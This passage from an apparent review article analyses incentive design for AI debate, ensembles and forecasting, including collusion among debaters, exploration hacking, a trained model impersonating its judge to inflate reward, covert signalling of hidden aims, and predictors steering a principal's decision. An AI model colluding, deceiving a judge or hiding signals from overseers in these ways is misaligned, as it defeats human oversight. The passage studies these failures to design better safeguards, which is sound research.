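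For a yes-or-no event with three or more forecasters, no strictly proper rule can exclude these purchases. To exclude them, honest reports would have to maximize a coalition's expected total under every member's belief. The expected total from any one set of reports is a straight line when plotted against belief. The highest total available at each belief forms a curve that is either straight or bowl-shaped. If two members believe 40% and 90%, the line for their coalition's honest reports would have to touch the curve at both points, which is possible only if the curve is straight between them. The same holds for every other pair of beliefs, so the curve is straight everywhere, and the coalition must earn the same whatever it reports, apart from edge cases at 0% and 100%.

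The total pay of any two forecasters, and of any three, would have to stay the same whatever those forecasters report. But if the total for three is fixed, and the total for two of them doesn't depend on what those two report, then the third's pay depends only on its own report. The same is true of each of the three, so each has a separate score. If those scores are strictly proper, their sum changes with the reports, which contradicts the fixed total.

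That argument does not settle Neyman and Roughgarden's question, because expected arbitrage requires every member to expect a higher total. With two forecasters, a rule that pays each its own score minus the other's prevents expected arbitrage. Whether such a rule exists for three or more appears to be still an open question. Neyman guesses, with 70% confidence, that none does.

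## 2018 to 2026: zero-sum pay for AI debaters and competing predictors

Two forecasters who each receive their own score minus the other's have nothing to gain from a joint lie, because their total is always zero. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using the same kind of pay to train two AI systems to argue over a question that is too hard for a person to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

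The proposal relies on disputes being easier to settle than whole problems. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that can be checked quickly. They also ran a small experiment in which two systems competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

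### A total that the debaters cannot change

A *proposer* suggests an answer and a *critic* argues against it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets the proposer's reward at r, the probability that the judge accepts the answer, and the critic's at 1 − r. The rewards add up to 1 whatever the debaters say, and to 100 over a hundred debates. Two debaters therefore have no opportunity for arbitrage or expected arbitrage, even if they disagree about what the judge will decide.

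Suppose the proposer's answer has a flaw. The critic wins 80% of the time if it points out the flaw and 20% of the time if it stays silent, so silence moves 0.60 of expected reward from the critic to the proposer. The proposer could stay silent in return in a later debate with the roles reversed, but each would then have the same total expected reward as without the deal.

Collusion also leaves the pair's total reward unchanged. Suppose each debater would get a separate benefit worth 0.05 if the judge accepted the flawed answer. The critic's silence makes acceptance 60 percentage points more likely, so it is worth 0.03 to each debater and 0.06 to the pair. A critic acting alone would still speak up, because silence would lose it 0.60 of reward to gain 0.03. The critic's own reward therefore protects the judge, and this protection fails if the proposer can make up the critic's loss, for instance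 by taking turns.

This calculation assumes that debaters care only about their average reward. Two evenly matched debaters who disliked risk would both prefer an agreed tie, with 0.50 each, to a contest that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0.

A critic that never mentions certain flaws would also stop training from working as intended. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires training to reach an equilibrium, where neither debater could raise its expected reward by changing how it behaves across all debates. Training has not reached equilibrium if the critic could win by pointing out a flaw but stays silent. But training reinforces only what a model tries, so a model could avoid learning a winning argument by never making it, which Buhl and colleagues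 call exploration hacking. As one test, they suggest training the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed, to see whether the proposer's reward falls. They call the lack of a robust guarantee against exploration hacking "a major gap" in their argument.

### Bonuses, a third debater and an interested judge

The forum post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns that modifications that look helpful might break debate by making the total reward depend on what the debaters do. Suppose each debater normally gets 0.50 if the judge is undecided, but a developer who wants clear verdicts subtracts 0.40 from both rewards in that case. The critic knows of a flaw that would leave the judge undecided. If it says nothing, the judge will still side with it 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.30. It would normally do better by mentioning the flaw and getting 0.50, but the penalty cuts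 that to 0.10. The critic therefore does better by staying silent, which also raises the pair's total from 0.20 to 1.

A penalty does less harm if it does not depend on the verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave debaters rewards of r and 1 − r, but subtracted a penalty for critiques that were too long and gave −1 for responses in the wrong format. The debaters could raise their combined reward by keeping to the format, but not by misleading the judge. The length penalty could still suppress a true objection that takes many words to explain.

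Adding a third debater lets two debaters gain by colluding, even if the total reward stays fixed. If three evenly matched debaters compete for a single reward of 1, any two can expect a combined 0.67. If those two agree to attack only the third, and this raises their joint chance of winning to 80%, they gain 0.13 and the third loses the same amount. An honest forecaster under relative scores loses in the same way when the other two collude.

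The judge can also join the coalition if, for example, a developer trains it too and rewards it whenever the debaters accept its verdict without protest. The three can then raise their total reward by avoiding disputes, much as agents can by approving each other's work. A judge that stays fixed during training and receives no reward has nothing to gain from a particular verdict. Buhl and colleagues consider a related danger in their design, which uses a model that imitates human judges. This model might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

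### Two newer designs

*Prover-estimator debate* aims to solve a problem with the original proposal. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard to check that neither side can find the false one. For example, a debater might claim that a large number is prime, then divide all the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, so they know one of the claims is false, but finding out which could take an impractical amount of computing.

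*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the opponent an easier task. The *prover* breaks the question into claims, and the *estimator* only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses one claim to pursue and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator says 70% and the prover says this is too low. If the claim turns out to be true, the prover earns 0.30 times a weight that grows from round to round, and the estimator loses the same amount. Human judgement settles the final round.

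Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the claims do not change the conclusion much. An estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover with limited extra computing. An early version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which three of them later found and corrected.

Their general definition of the game is zero-sum, since the prover receives V and the estimator −V, but the step-by-step protocol is less clear. Before the first round, the prover receives a small reward if its answer matches a "yes" or "no" drawn at random using the estimator's probability, and the protocol lists no matching deduction for the estimator. If a developer implemented it that way, the pair could secure this reward by having the estimator assign probability 1 to the prover's answer. With three levels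 of claims and weights that double each round, the reward is 1/16, compared with up to 1 in the final round. Subtracting it from the estimator's reward, as the general definition requires, would remove the incentive to collude.

*Collaborative debate* is designed without a fixed total reward. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* In competitive debate, each debater's goal is to have the judge choose its side. In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters' goal is to agree with each other. In collaborative debate, each debater's goal is to send messages that give the judge as much new information as possible about the correct answer.

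| Design | Reward of each debater | Total | How the pair could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive debate | r and 1 − r | 1 | Not possible |
| The version used by Kenton and colleagues | The same, with penalties for length and format | At most 1 | By avoiding penalties |
| Prover-estimator debate, as defined | V and −V | 0 | Not possible |
| Prover-estimator debate, if only the prover's account includes the initial reward | As above, plus the initial reward for the prover | The initial reward | By agreeing on the first answer |
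| Consensus-seeking debate | The probability that they agree, for both | Twice that probability | By agreeing on any answer |
| Collaborative debate | The information each adds about the correct answer | The sum of that information | By informing the judge |

The reward in the last row can't be calculated without already knowing the correct answer. It also rewards debaters for being informative, whether or not they are honest. A debater that always named the wrong one of two answers would be as informative as one that always named the right one, provided the judge knew to reverse its answers. In their experiments, Chen, Niu and colleagues gave the debaters no reward and instead told them in the prompt to collaborate. A developer who wanted to train models with the reward in the last row would need a substitute for it, such as the judge's confidence, which two debaters could raise together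 by being persuasive.

### What debate training did

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. They kept the correct answers out of the training and compared the verdicts with them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate runs, the trained model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share of the votes as its reward.

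Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up after peaking.

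| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain in peak accuracy was only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider lasting accuracy more important, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

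The runs closest to a test of collusion used prompts instructing the debaters to mislead the judge. The proposer was supposed to give a wrong answer, and the critic was supposed to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. At first the proposer followed the instruction, although it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems. When both debaters had these instructions and the judge was weakened, peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates without the instructions, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

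This suggests that the reward can overcome an instruction to collude, but the test was mild, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The critic's instruction conflicted with its reward only when the proposer was wrong. When the proposer was right, both favored attacking. The debaters also gained nothing by following the prompt. A model that had learned a hidden goal in earlier training might be harder to change with this reward.

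To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. The judge became easier to fool, but letting the proposer reply to the critic offset much of this. The arguments also got worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations.

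Zero-sum pay gives each debater as much reason to fool the judge as to inform it. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because the critic earned reward only for objections.

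Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium that is good in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate, on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They matched the rewards to the theory, but concluded that the incentives it describes do not fit the way such training changes a model.

### The case for debaters that cooperate

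Some researchers think competition itself is the problem. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put language models in zero-sum debates under extreme pressure to win and found that the models behaved unreliably and did worse at the task.

Chen, Niu and colleagues explain such results by comparing debate with "cheap talk", economists' term for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. If debaters care only about winning, their messages may contain no information about the truth, and a sensible judge will then ignore them. The researchers call this an equilibrium because neither debater can gain by changing what it says. Competition therefore cannot guarantee that the judge does better than it would alone. Real judges may do worse than they would alone, because they fall for overconfident claims and invented evidence. Consensus-seeking debaters, by contrast,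 drop disagreements that could have corrected the judge.

In this test, pairs of models looked for errors in answers from GPT-4, an older model. The table shows average scores over ten runs, out of 100, with extra weight given to catching every error.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
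| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

Collaborative debate beat the other two kinds for both pairs, but it beat the better model working alone only when the two models were about equally good. Its score also depended much less on which model was the judge. In one comparison, changing the judge moved the score by 22.9 points for competitive debate and 0.03 for collaborative debate.

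The experiment is better evidence than the theory. The proof that collaborative debate does at least as well as the other two kinds is based on the worst equilibrium of competitive debate and the best equilibria of collaborative debate and the third kind, so part of the ranking comes from the definitions. Chen, Niu and colleagues accept that competitive debates can be informative and that earlier studies found some that were. The cheap-talk model also leaves out a judge's ability to check a disputed claim, which is central to the original proposal.

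Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides by observing its verdicts on T questions, whereas most theory assumes they already know. They never see the correct answers. One debater loses each round, so their losses always add up to T.

Lechner and colleagues show that telling each debater to minimize its worst-case losses can fail. A proposer with unbeatable arguments could defeat the critic in every round, so the critic's worst case is losing all T rounds, whatever its strategy. By this standard every strategy is equally good, including always supporting the proposer. In one example, a critic that always supports the proposer leaves the proposer with a one in four chance of giving the same wrong answer forever. They suggest judging the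 critic by its *regret* instead, which ignores the rounds it could not have won. In the same example, a critic with no regret always objects, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Opposed debaters can fail even with the better goal of minimizing their worst-case regret. In another example, the answer to one special question is unknown, and the answer to every other question is "no". On the others, the proposer also has to guess which of two arguments the judge will find conclusive, so even a good proposer can expect to lose half of them. Lechner and colleagues proved that these opposed debaters can make T/2 mistakes here, while cooperating debaters make at most one.

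The theorem shows only that the opposed goal does not require the proposer to learn. It does not show that the goal prevents learning. The best a proposer can guarantee is to lose half the rounds, so a proposer that answers the special question wrongly half the time still meets that standard. A proposer that learns the answer from the judge's first verdict also meets it, and makes at most one mistake.

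Lechner and colleagues conclude that training with cooperating agents might be promising and deserves more study. They also find that learning from debate is very sensitive to a judge's errors. If the best cooperating debaters make d mistakes on a class of problems when the judge is always right, k wrong verdicts can raise that number to a multiple of k × d. In some ordinary learning problems, by contrast, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes.

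Both arguments for cooperation assume debaters that want the judge to reach the truth. Lechner and colleagues define cooperating debaters as ones that minimize mistakes, but in their model nobody reveals the mistakes, so a principal could not pay debaters for avoiding them. It could only pay both debaters for something it can see, such as a confident verdict. Even without side payments, they could raise this pooled reward together by misleading the judge, whereas competition at least gives one of them a reason to object.

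### Honest arguments with a hidden purpose

Even a debater that always argues for the correct answer usually has several honest ways to win. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that it can choose the one that also serves another aim. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a second belief that the debater chose.

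They add a hidden aim to the debater's reward, so that its total value is

task reward + λ × success at the hidden aim,

where λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. If two arguments win equally often, any λ above zero settles the choice between them. The debater needs no agreement with its opponent and gives up no reward. Fixing the two debaters' total does not help, because the total concerns only who wins.

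Holland and colleagues show this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and can shift each one slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but the judge's record gradually reveals more about the fact. In the simplest case, the shifts would have to be smaller than 1/2,400, so revealing much this way would take a very long debate, probably millions of steps. Choosing which evidence to present, as in the bridge example, might influence a judge much faster, but the model does not measure this.

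Giving debaters a bonus for accuracy may not solve the problem, since they could value the hidden aim more than the bonus. Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge a pattern of small errors in the same direction, even if no single error is large enough to object to. This limits the signalling they studied, but it gives the judge more work and does not remove all hidden information from the record.

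### Predictors that steer a decision

Zero-sum pay can also remove a single AI system's reason to manipulate the person who relies on it. Suppose a doctor asks a model how likely a patient is to recover under each of two treatments. The doctor chooses the treatment with the higher predicted chance and gives the model a quadratic score for its prediction about that treatment. The true chances are 50% with treatment A and 25% with treatment B. If the model reports both honestly, the doctor chooses A and the model's expected score is 0.50. If it instead reports 20% for A and an honest 25% for B, the doctor chooses B, so the false prediction about A is never tested and the model's expected score is 0.625.

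The model has an incentive to favor B because its result is easier to predict. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the same example with the logarithmic score in 2010. They proved that if the principal always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single predictor.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids this problem by asking two or more predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. If two predictors know the true chances and report them, each receives zero whichever treatment the doctor chooses. Steering the doctor towards B would raise both scores by 0.125, but the difference would still be zero.

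When predictions conflict, the doctor in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable one for each treatment. If one predictor gives A a 20% chance of working and the other honestly gives it 50%, the doctor believes the 50% and still chooses A. If one predictor falsely gives B an 80% chance, the doctor chooses B, but a rival that honestly predicts 25% then earns 0.605 on average, and the dishonest predictor loses the same amount on average.

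Hudson's main theorem says that under this arrangement the principal takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every predictor reports the truth about that action. Predictors lose no reward by being honest about the other actions. The proof first shows that each predictor's expected reward in any equilibrium is zero. If someone misreported the chosen action, a rival could report the truth without changing the decision and would then expect more than zero, so this could not be an equilibrium. A second theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create such an incentive for honesty by accident.

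A principal may not want to ignore the less favourable predictions, so Hudson also considers averaging them. This works with two predictors. With three or more, all of them might understate the best action, and no single predictor could raise the average enough to correct the decision. Hudson solves this with a theorem on coalitions, which lets groups of predictors change their reports together. A group of all but one can raise the average enough to get the best action chosen, and profit at the expense of the predictor that is still lying.

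Coalitions therefore help the principal in this theorem, whereas they do harm in the rest of the theory. The theorem leaves out side payments, but they would make no difference under its assumptions. If everyone knows the true chances, a coalition facing honest outsiders can't expect its members to score better on average than the outsiders, so its expected total is at most zero, which is what it gets by being honest.

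Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. A simulated principal chose among the actions based on the predictions, and training rewarded the networks for influencing that choice if doing so improved their scores. Networks trained alone became very accurate about the actions the principal took but much less accurate about the rest, and the principal's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and the principal's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also corrected networks that had already learned to steer the principal's choice. It worked best when the two competing predictions came from slightly different versions of the same network, and in that case it worked better than training without any influence on the decision.

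### When the predictors disagree

Hudson's formula pays a multiple of the relative scores described earlier. With n predictors,

own score − average of the others = n/(n − 1) × (own score − average of all n).

With three predictors, two who disagree can still profit at the third's expense by misreporting, and they gain 1.5 times what they would under relative scores. Suppose the predictors put the chance of recovery with treatment A at 40%, 50% and 90%. If the first and third both report 65%, and the doctor still chooses A, they gain 0.125 between them whether or not the patient recovers.

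The theorems rule this out by assuming that every predictor knows the true probabilities, which leaves no disagreement to exploit.

Without that assumption, even a predictor acting alone can have a reason to steer the decision. Suppose two predictors agree that treatment B works 70% of the time. The first believes that treatment A works 60% of the time, while the second reports 10%. If the first reports honestly, the doctor chooses B and both predictors receive zero. If it instead reports 71% for A, the doctor chooses A, which both predictors consider the worse treatment. The first predictor then expects to earn 0.476, because it thinks the second is badly wrong about A.

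Hudson leaves differences in information to future work, and considers them less of a concern when both predictors are part of the same model. The two slightly different versions in the experiment did disagree, and zero-sum training still made them more accurate. But they had no way to coordinate their reports or share their rewards.

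## 2021 to 2026: dividing reward within an ensemble of models

A principal who combines several forecasts into one must decide how much credit each forecaster deserves. Public forecasting sites faced this problem before the builders of AI ensembles did. Sempere and Lawsen found that these sites often reward something other than accuracy, even when every forecaster acts alone.

Good Judgment Open, for example, averages a forecaster's score over the time a question stays open, and counts a question in full even if it resolves early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. Forecasts from the first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only about 4% of the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% at first. The company told Sempere and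 Lawsen that it already knew about this flaw.

Prizes for the top few places distort forecasts too. In a simulated contest with five questions and 30 rivals, a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. It raised this to 17.3% by misstating its certainty on two questions. On sites that use relative scores, a forecaster who knows nothing can profit by copying the community's average. This is the same one-player arbitrage that Chen and colleagues found in betting pools.

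Sempere and Lawsen's collaborative rule pays each forecaster based on their own score and the group's, minus the score of a starting forecast that the organizer supplies. They warn that the organizer has to pay the resulting amount directly, because the forecasters become rivals again if it only determines their shares of a fixed prize. Paying directly means the organizer can't know in advance how much the contest will cost.

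The rule does not stop forecasters from forming a coalition. If the principal gives the two scores equal weight, the 40%, 50% and 90% forecasters can all report 60% and gain 0.14 in total, regardless of the weather. Because their average stays at 60%, they keep half of what they would gain under separate scores. Sempere and Lawsen also mention the possibility of approximating each forecaster's Shapley value, a measure of contribution from cooperative game theory.

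### Three ways to split the credit

In *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, Conitzer (2012) describes three agents, two of whom hold the same piece of information while the third holds a different one. Either piece alone puts the chance of an event at 70%, and both together put it at 90%. If the principal scores each agent separately, all three receive the same reward, so the principal pays twice for the shared piece and gives no extra credit for the other.

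To divide credit differently, the principal first needs a value for every group of agents. A group's value is the score of the forecast the principal would make from that group's reports, minus the score of the forecast it would make with no reports. If the forecast with no reports is 50%, the information in Conitzer's example is worth 0.48 under the quadratic score when the event happens.

An *equal split* gives each agent a third of this value. *Marginal contribution* gives each agent the value of the whole group minus the value of the group without that agent. The *Shapley value* gives each agent the average value it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible joining order. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to credit language models that work together, lists four properties that only this rule combines: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable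 models receive equal credit, a model that never changes the result receives nothing, and a model's credit in a combined game equals the sum of its credits in the separate games.

| Split | Each agent with the shared information | The third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shapley value | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Conitzer proved that under all three splits, an agent acting alone does best to be honest if the others are honest. In his model, agents report the information itself, and the principal calculates the probability. For the Shapley value, the proof also requires that agents don't know one another's information, because an agent that knew another's information would prefer to report it too.

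An ensemble of language models usually gives the principal only probabilities, which it then averages, and Conitzer's guarantee no longer applies.

### Two copies and an outlier

Suppose two models have the same weather data and each forecasts a 40% chance of rain, while a third has different data and forecasts 90%. None of them updates its estimate after seeing the others' forecasts. The principal averages the reports, which gives 56.7%, and values each group of models at the quadratic score of its average report, minus 0.50. The table shows what honest models receive if it rains and if it stays dry.

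| Split | Each 40% model | 90% model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.04 / −0.05 | 0.04 / −0.05 | 0.12 / −0.14 |
| Marginal contribution | −0.13 / 0.20 | 0.34 / −0.32 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Shapley value | −0.15 / 0.26 | 0.43 / −0.66 | 0.12 / −0.14 |

Even a model acting alone can now gain by misreporting its forecast. Under an equal split or marginal contribution, a model whose true forecast is 40% has the highest expected reward when the ensemble average is as close to 40% as possible, so it reports 0%. Under the Shapley value it reports about 31%. The misreport is smaller because the model comes first in a third of the possible joining orders, and in those orders its credit depends only on its own forecast.

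With an equal split, no coalition can guarantee itself a gain, because every share depends only on the average, and moving the average lowers its score in one kind of weather. When models pool separate scores, they gain by all reporting their average, but here the principal has already averaged the reports. The two 40% models can still expect to gain by both reporting 15%, which lowers the average to 40%.

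Marginal contribution works much worse. The three models' total pay is exactly half the sum of the squared distances between their reports and the average report, whether or not it rains. The principal pays the group for disagreeing, regardless of accuracy. If the models report 0%, 0% and 100%, their total rises from 0.08 to 0.33 under either outcome. The two 40% models can also raise their pay without the third by reporting 0% and 100%. They gain 0.20 if it stays dry and 0.33 if it rains, even though they have the same information and agree. Each one's forecast looks more valuable because the group would be far off without it.

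Under the Shapley value, the shares add up to the score of the combined forecast, so the three models together have no sure gain, but a pair that disagrees does. If one 40% model and the 90% model both report 65%, they together gain 0.03 whatever the weather, and the other 40% model loses the same amount.

| Split | Best report of a 40% model acting alone | Sure gain for the two 40% models | Sure gain for a 40% and a 90% model | Sure gain for all three |
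|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0% | None | None | None |
| Marginal contribution | 0% | At least 0.20 | At least 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | About 31% | None | 0.03 | None |

### Copies under the Shapley value

One operator might also enter the same model twice. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies this for games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less to a larger group. It proves that under the Shapley value, a player who adds a copy of itself never loses and may gain, even though the copy contributes nothing new.

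Conitzer's example shows why, if the two agents with the same information are accounts of one operator. When the event happens, that information is worth 0.32 if it arrives first and 0.16 if it arrives second. With one account, the operator comes first half the time and receives 0.24 on average. With two, at least one account joins before the other agent in two thirds of the orders, so the operator's average rises to 0.27. More accounts would bring the operator closer to 0.32 and the other agent closer to 0.16.

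The operator gains the same 0.027 if the event doesn't happen. But the operator loses 0.027 by copying if the other agent's information points the opposite way and brings the combined forecast back to 50%, because arriving second is then better. An operator who considers the gain and the loss equally likely expects to break even. Copying increases the expected reward only if the agents' information overlaps, which seems likely for language models trained on much the same text.

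*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using the Shapley value to assign credit in systems of several language models, and claims that an agent duplicating another's work earns almost nothing. That is true if each agent is credited with its marginal contribution, but under the Shapley value the two copies in Conitzer's example earn 0.13 each.

Developers may have good reason to prefer the Shapley value anyway. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) trains a language model on groups of its own attempts at a problem. When several attempts follow the same line of reasoning, removing any one of them changes nothing, so marginal contribution gives none of them credit. The Shapley value divides the credit equally among them. If the values of different lines of reasoning simply add up, further copies of a line do not increase its total credit.

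*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares three ways of crediting language-model agents for the same piece of work. Two agents report the same finding, and a third makes only false claims. Rewarding individual success rewards the shared finding twice. A team reward gives the third agent as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the reward for the shared finding between the two agents that reported it and penalizes each agent for its own false claims.

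The *Banzhaf value*, another rule that Han and colleagues examined, averages a player's contribution over all possible groups instead of all orders. Two players receive the same total whether they merge or stay separate, so an operator gains nothing by adding one copy. In Conitzer's example, the operator receives 0.24 with one account or two. But the shares no longer add up to the total. With two accounts, they sum to 0.44 instead of 0.48.

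A player might also split itself into two weaker identities that aren't copies. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that this can raise or lower the player's total power under the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to voting. Suppose three parties have two votes each, and a motion needs all six. Each party has a third of the power. If one splits into two parties with one vote each, all four parties are needed and each has a quarter of the power, so the two halves together have half. If the motion needs only five votes, the same split reduces that party's power from a third to a sixth, because either half can replace the other.

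*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to redistribute reward among self-interested language-model agents, giving each a reason to help the others. This already provides the transfers of reward that would otherwise be the hardest part of a side contract for the agents to arrange.

### WALLA: wagers as weights

The splits above give every model the same weight in the combined forecast. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) proposes a family of rules called WALLA, in which each language model submits a forecast and a wager. The principal averages the forecasts, using the wagers as weights. The principal doesn't need access to the models' internal workings or private data, so the models can belong to different companies.

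A model that wagers w receives

w × (own score − baseline − c × w),

where the baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and c is a positive number that the principal chooses. The last term acts as a tax that grows with the square of the wager.

Because this is a leave-one-out baseline, a model acting alone maximizes its expected reward by forecasting honestly, whatever positive wager it makes. Unlike in the weighted-score pool, this remains true even if the model changes its belief after learning the others' beliefs.

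Because of the tax, the size of a model's wager shows how large an advantage it expects. In the older pool, a participant that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, and any other participant should stake nothing. Under WALLA, a model's best wager is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c, or zero if it expects no advantage. If c is 1/2, the best wager equals the expected advantage.

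The principal can choose between two baselines. *WALLA I* uses the wager-weighted average of the other models' scores, and *WALLA II* uses the score of their wager-weighted average forecast. Suppose the 40%, 50% and 90% forecasters take part under WALLA I, c is 1/2, and each expects the other two to wager equal amounts. Their best wagers are then 0.26, 0.17 and 0.41. The outlier, at 90%, wagers most because it expects the others to do badly, whether or not it is right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident models may wager too much.

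WALLA I satisfies normality, meaning that no model expects to benefit when a rival improves, but it allows one-player arbitrage. If two models report 40% and 90% with equal wagers, a third can report 65% and beat the baseline by 0.125 whatever the outcome. After the tax, the third model can earn at most about 0.008, by wagering 0.125. WALLA II prevents one-player arbitrage but gives up normality, the same trade-off that Chen and colleagues faced in their no-arbitrage pool.

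Neither variant balances its budget. Luo and colleagues proved that the principal's loss on a question is at most the square of the score's range, divided by 4c. With the quadratic score and c at 1/2, the limit is 2, regardless of how many models take part or how much they wager. A higher c lowers the limit but also makes the wagers smaller.

### What the experiments found

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open models of seven to nine billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set its wager. The network takes the model's internal state after the question as input and is trained on the payouts. What a model's best wager would have been can be calculated from its own payout and wager, so training doesn't require the other models' forecasts.

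They compared WALLA with seven other methods. The strongest was usually *stacked generalization*, in which one central network receives the internal states of all the models and learns how to weight them. The table shows the percentage of questions the combined forecast got right.

| Test | Plain average | WALLA I | WALLA II | Stacked generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Aloe, one of which sees the relevant medical abstract | 71.7 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
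| Four different models on medical exam questions | 76.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| Four different models on general knowledge | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Four different models, one with a relevant abstract and one with an irrelevant one | 74.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 84.4 |

On the medical exam questions, WALLA also beat the best single model, Aloe, which scored 79.8%. On general knowledge, it only roughly matched Gemma 2, at 87.2%.

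A synthetic forecasting test shows why the principal shouldn't just trust the most confident model. Without evidence, each copy of Gemma 2 started from a probability near 10% or 90%. Only one copy saw the evidence, which often moved the correct probability closer to 50%, so that copy looked less confident than the others. With four copies, the combined forecast missed the correct probability by an average of 44 percentage points when the copies were weighted by confidence, 33 when they were weighted equally, and 9 under WALLA. With twelve copies, WALLA's error grew to about 24 points, because even small wagers from eleven uninformed copies added up.

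The learned wagers were not always profitable. On general-knowledge questions, all four models lost money on average, although the losses were small and, for two models, within the margin of error. When the researchers adjusted Gemma 2's forecasts to make its confidence more realistic, its losses shrank on both sets of questions. This supports their claim that WALLA rewards models for being well calibrated.

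These results provide little evidence about honesty, because the training changed only the wagers, so no model could learn to give false forecasts, alone or with others.

### A pair of models under WALLA

Luo and colleagues list WALLA as resistant to manipulation, but their proofs consider only one model at a time, and a pair of models can exploit both variants. They don't discuss collusion or duplicate accounts.

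Suppose the 40%, 50% and 90% forecasters each wager the same fixed amount, w. The tax then doesn't depend on their reports, so, apart from scale, WALLA I pays the same as relative scores and WALLA II pays the same as the no-arbitrage pool. If the 40% and 90% forecasters both report 65% while the 50% forecaster stays honest, the pair gains the amounts in the table whether or not it rains.

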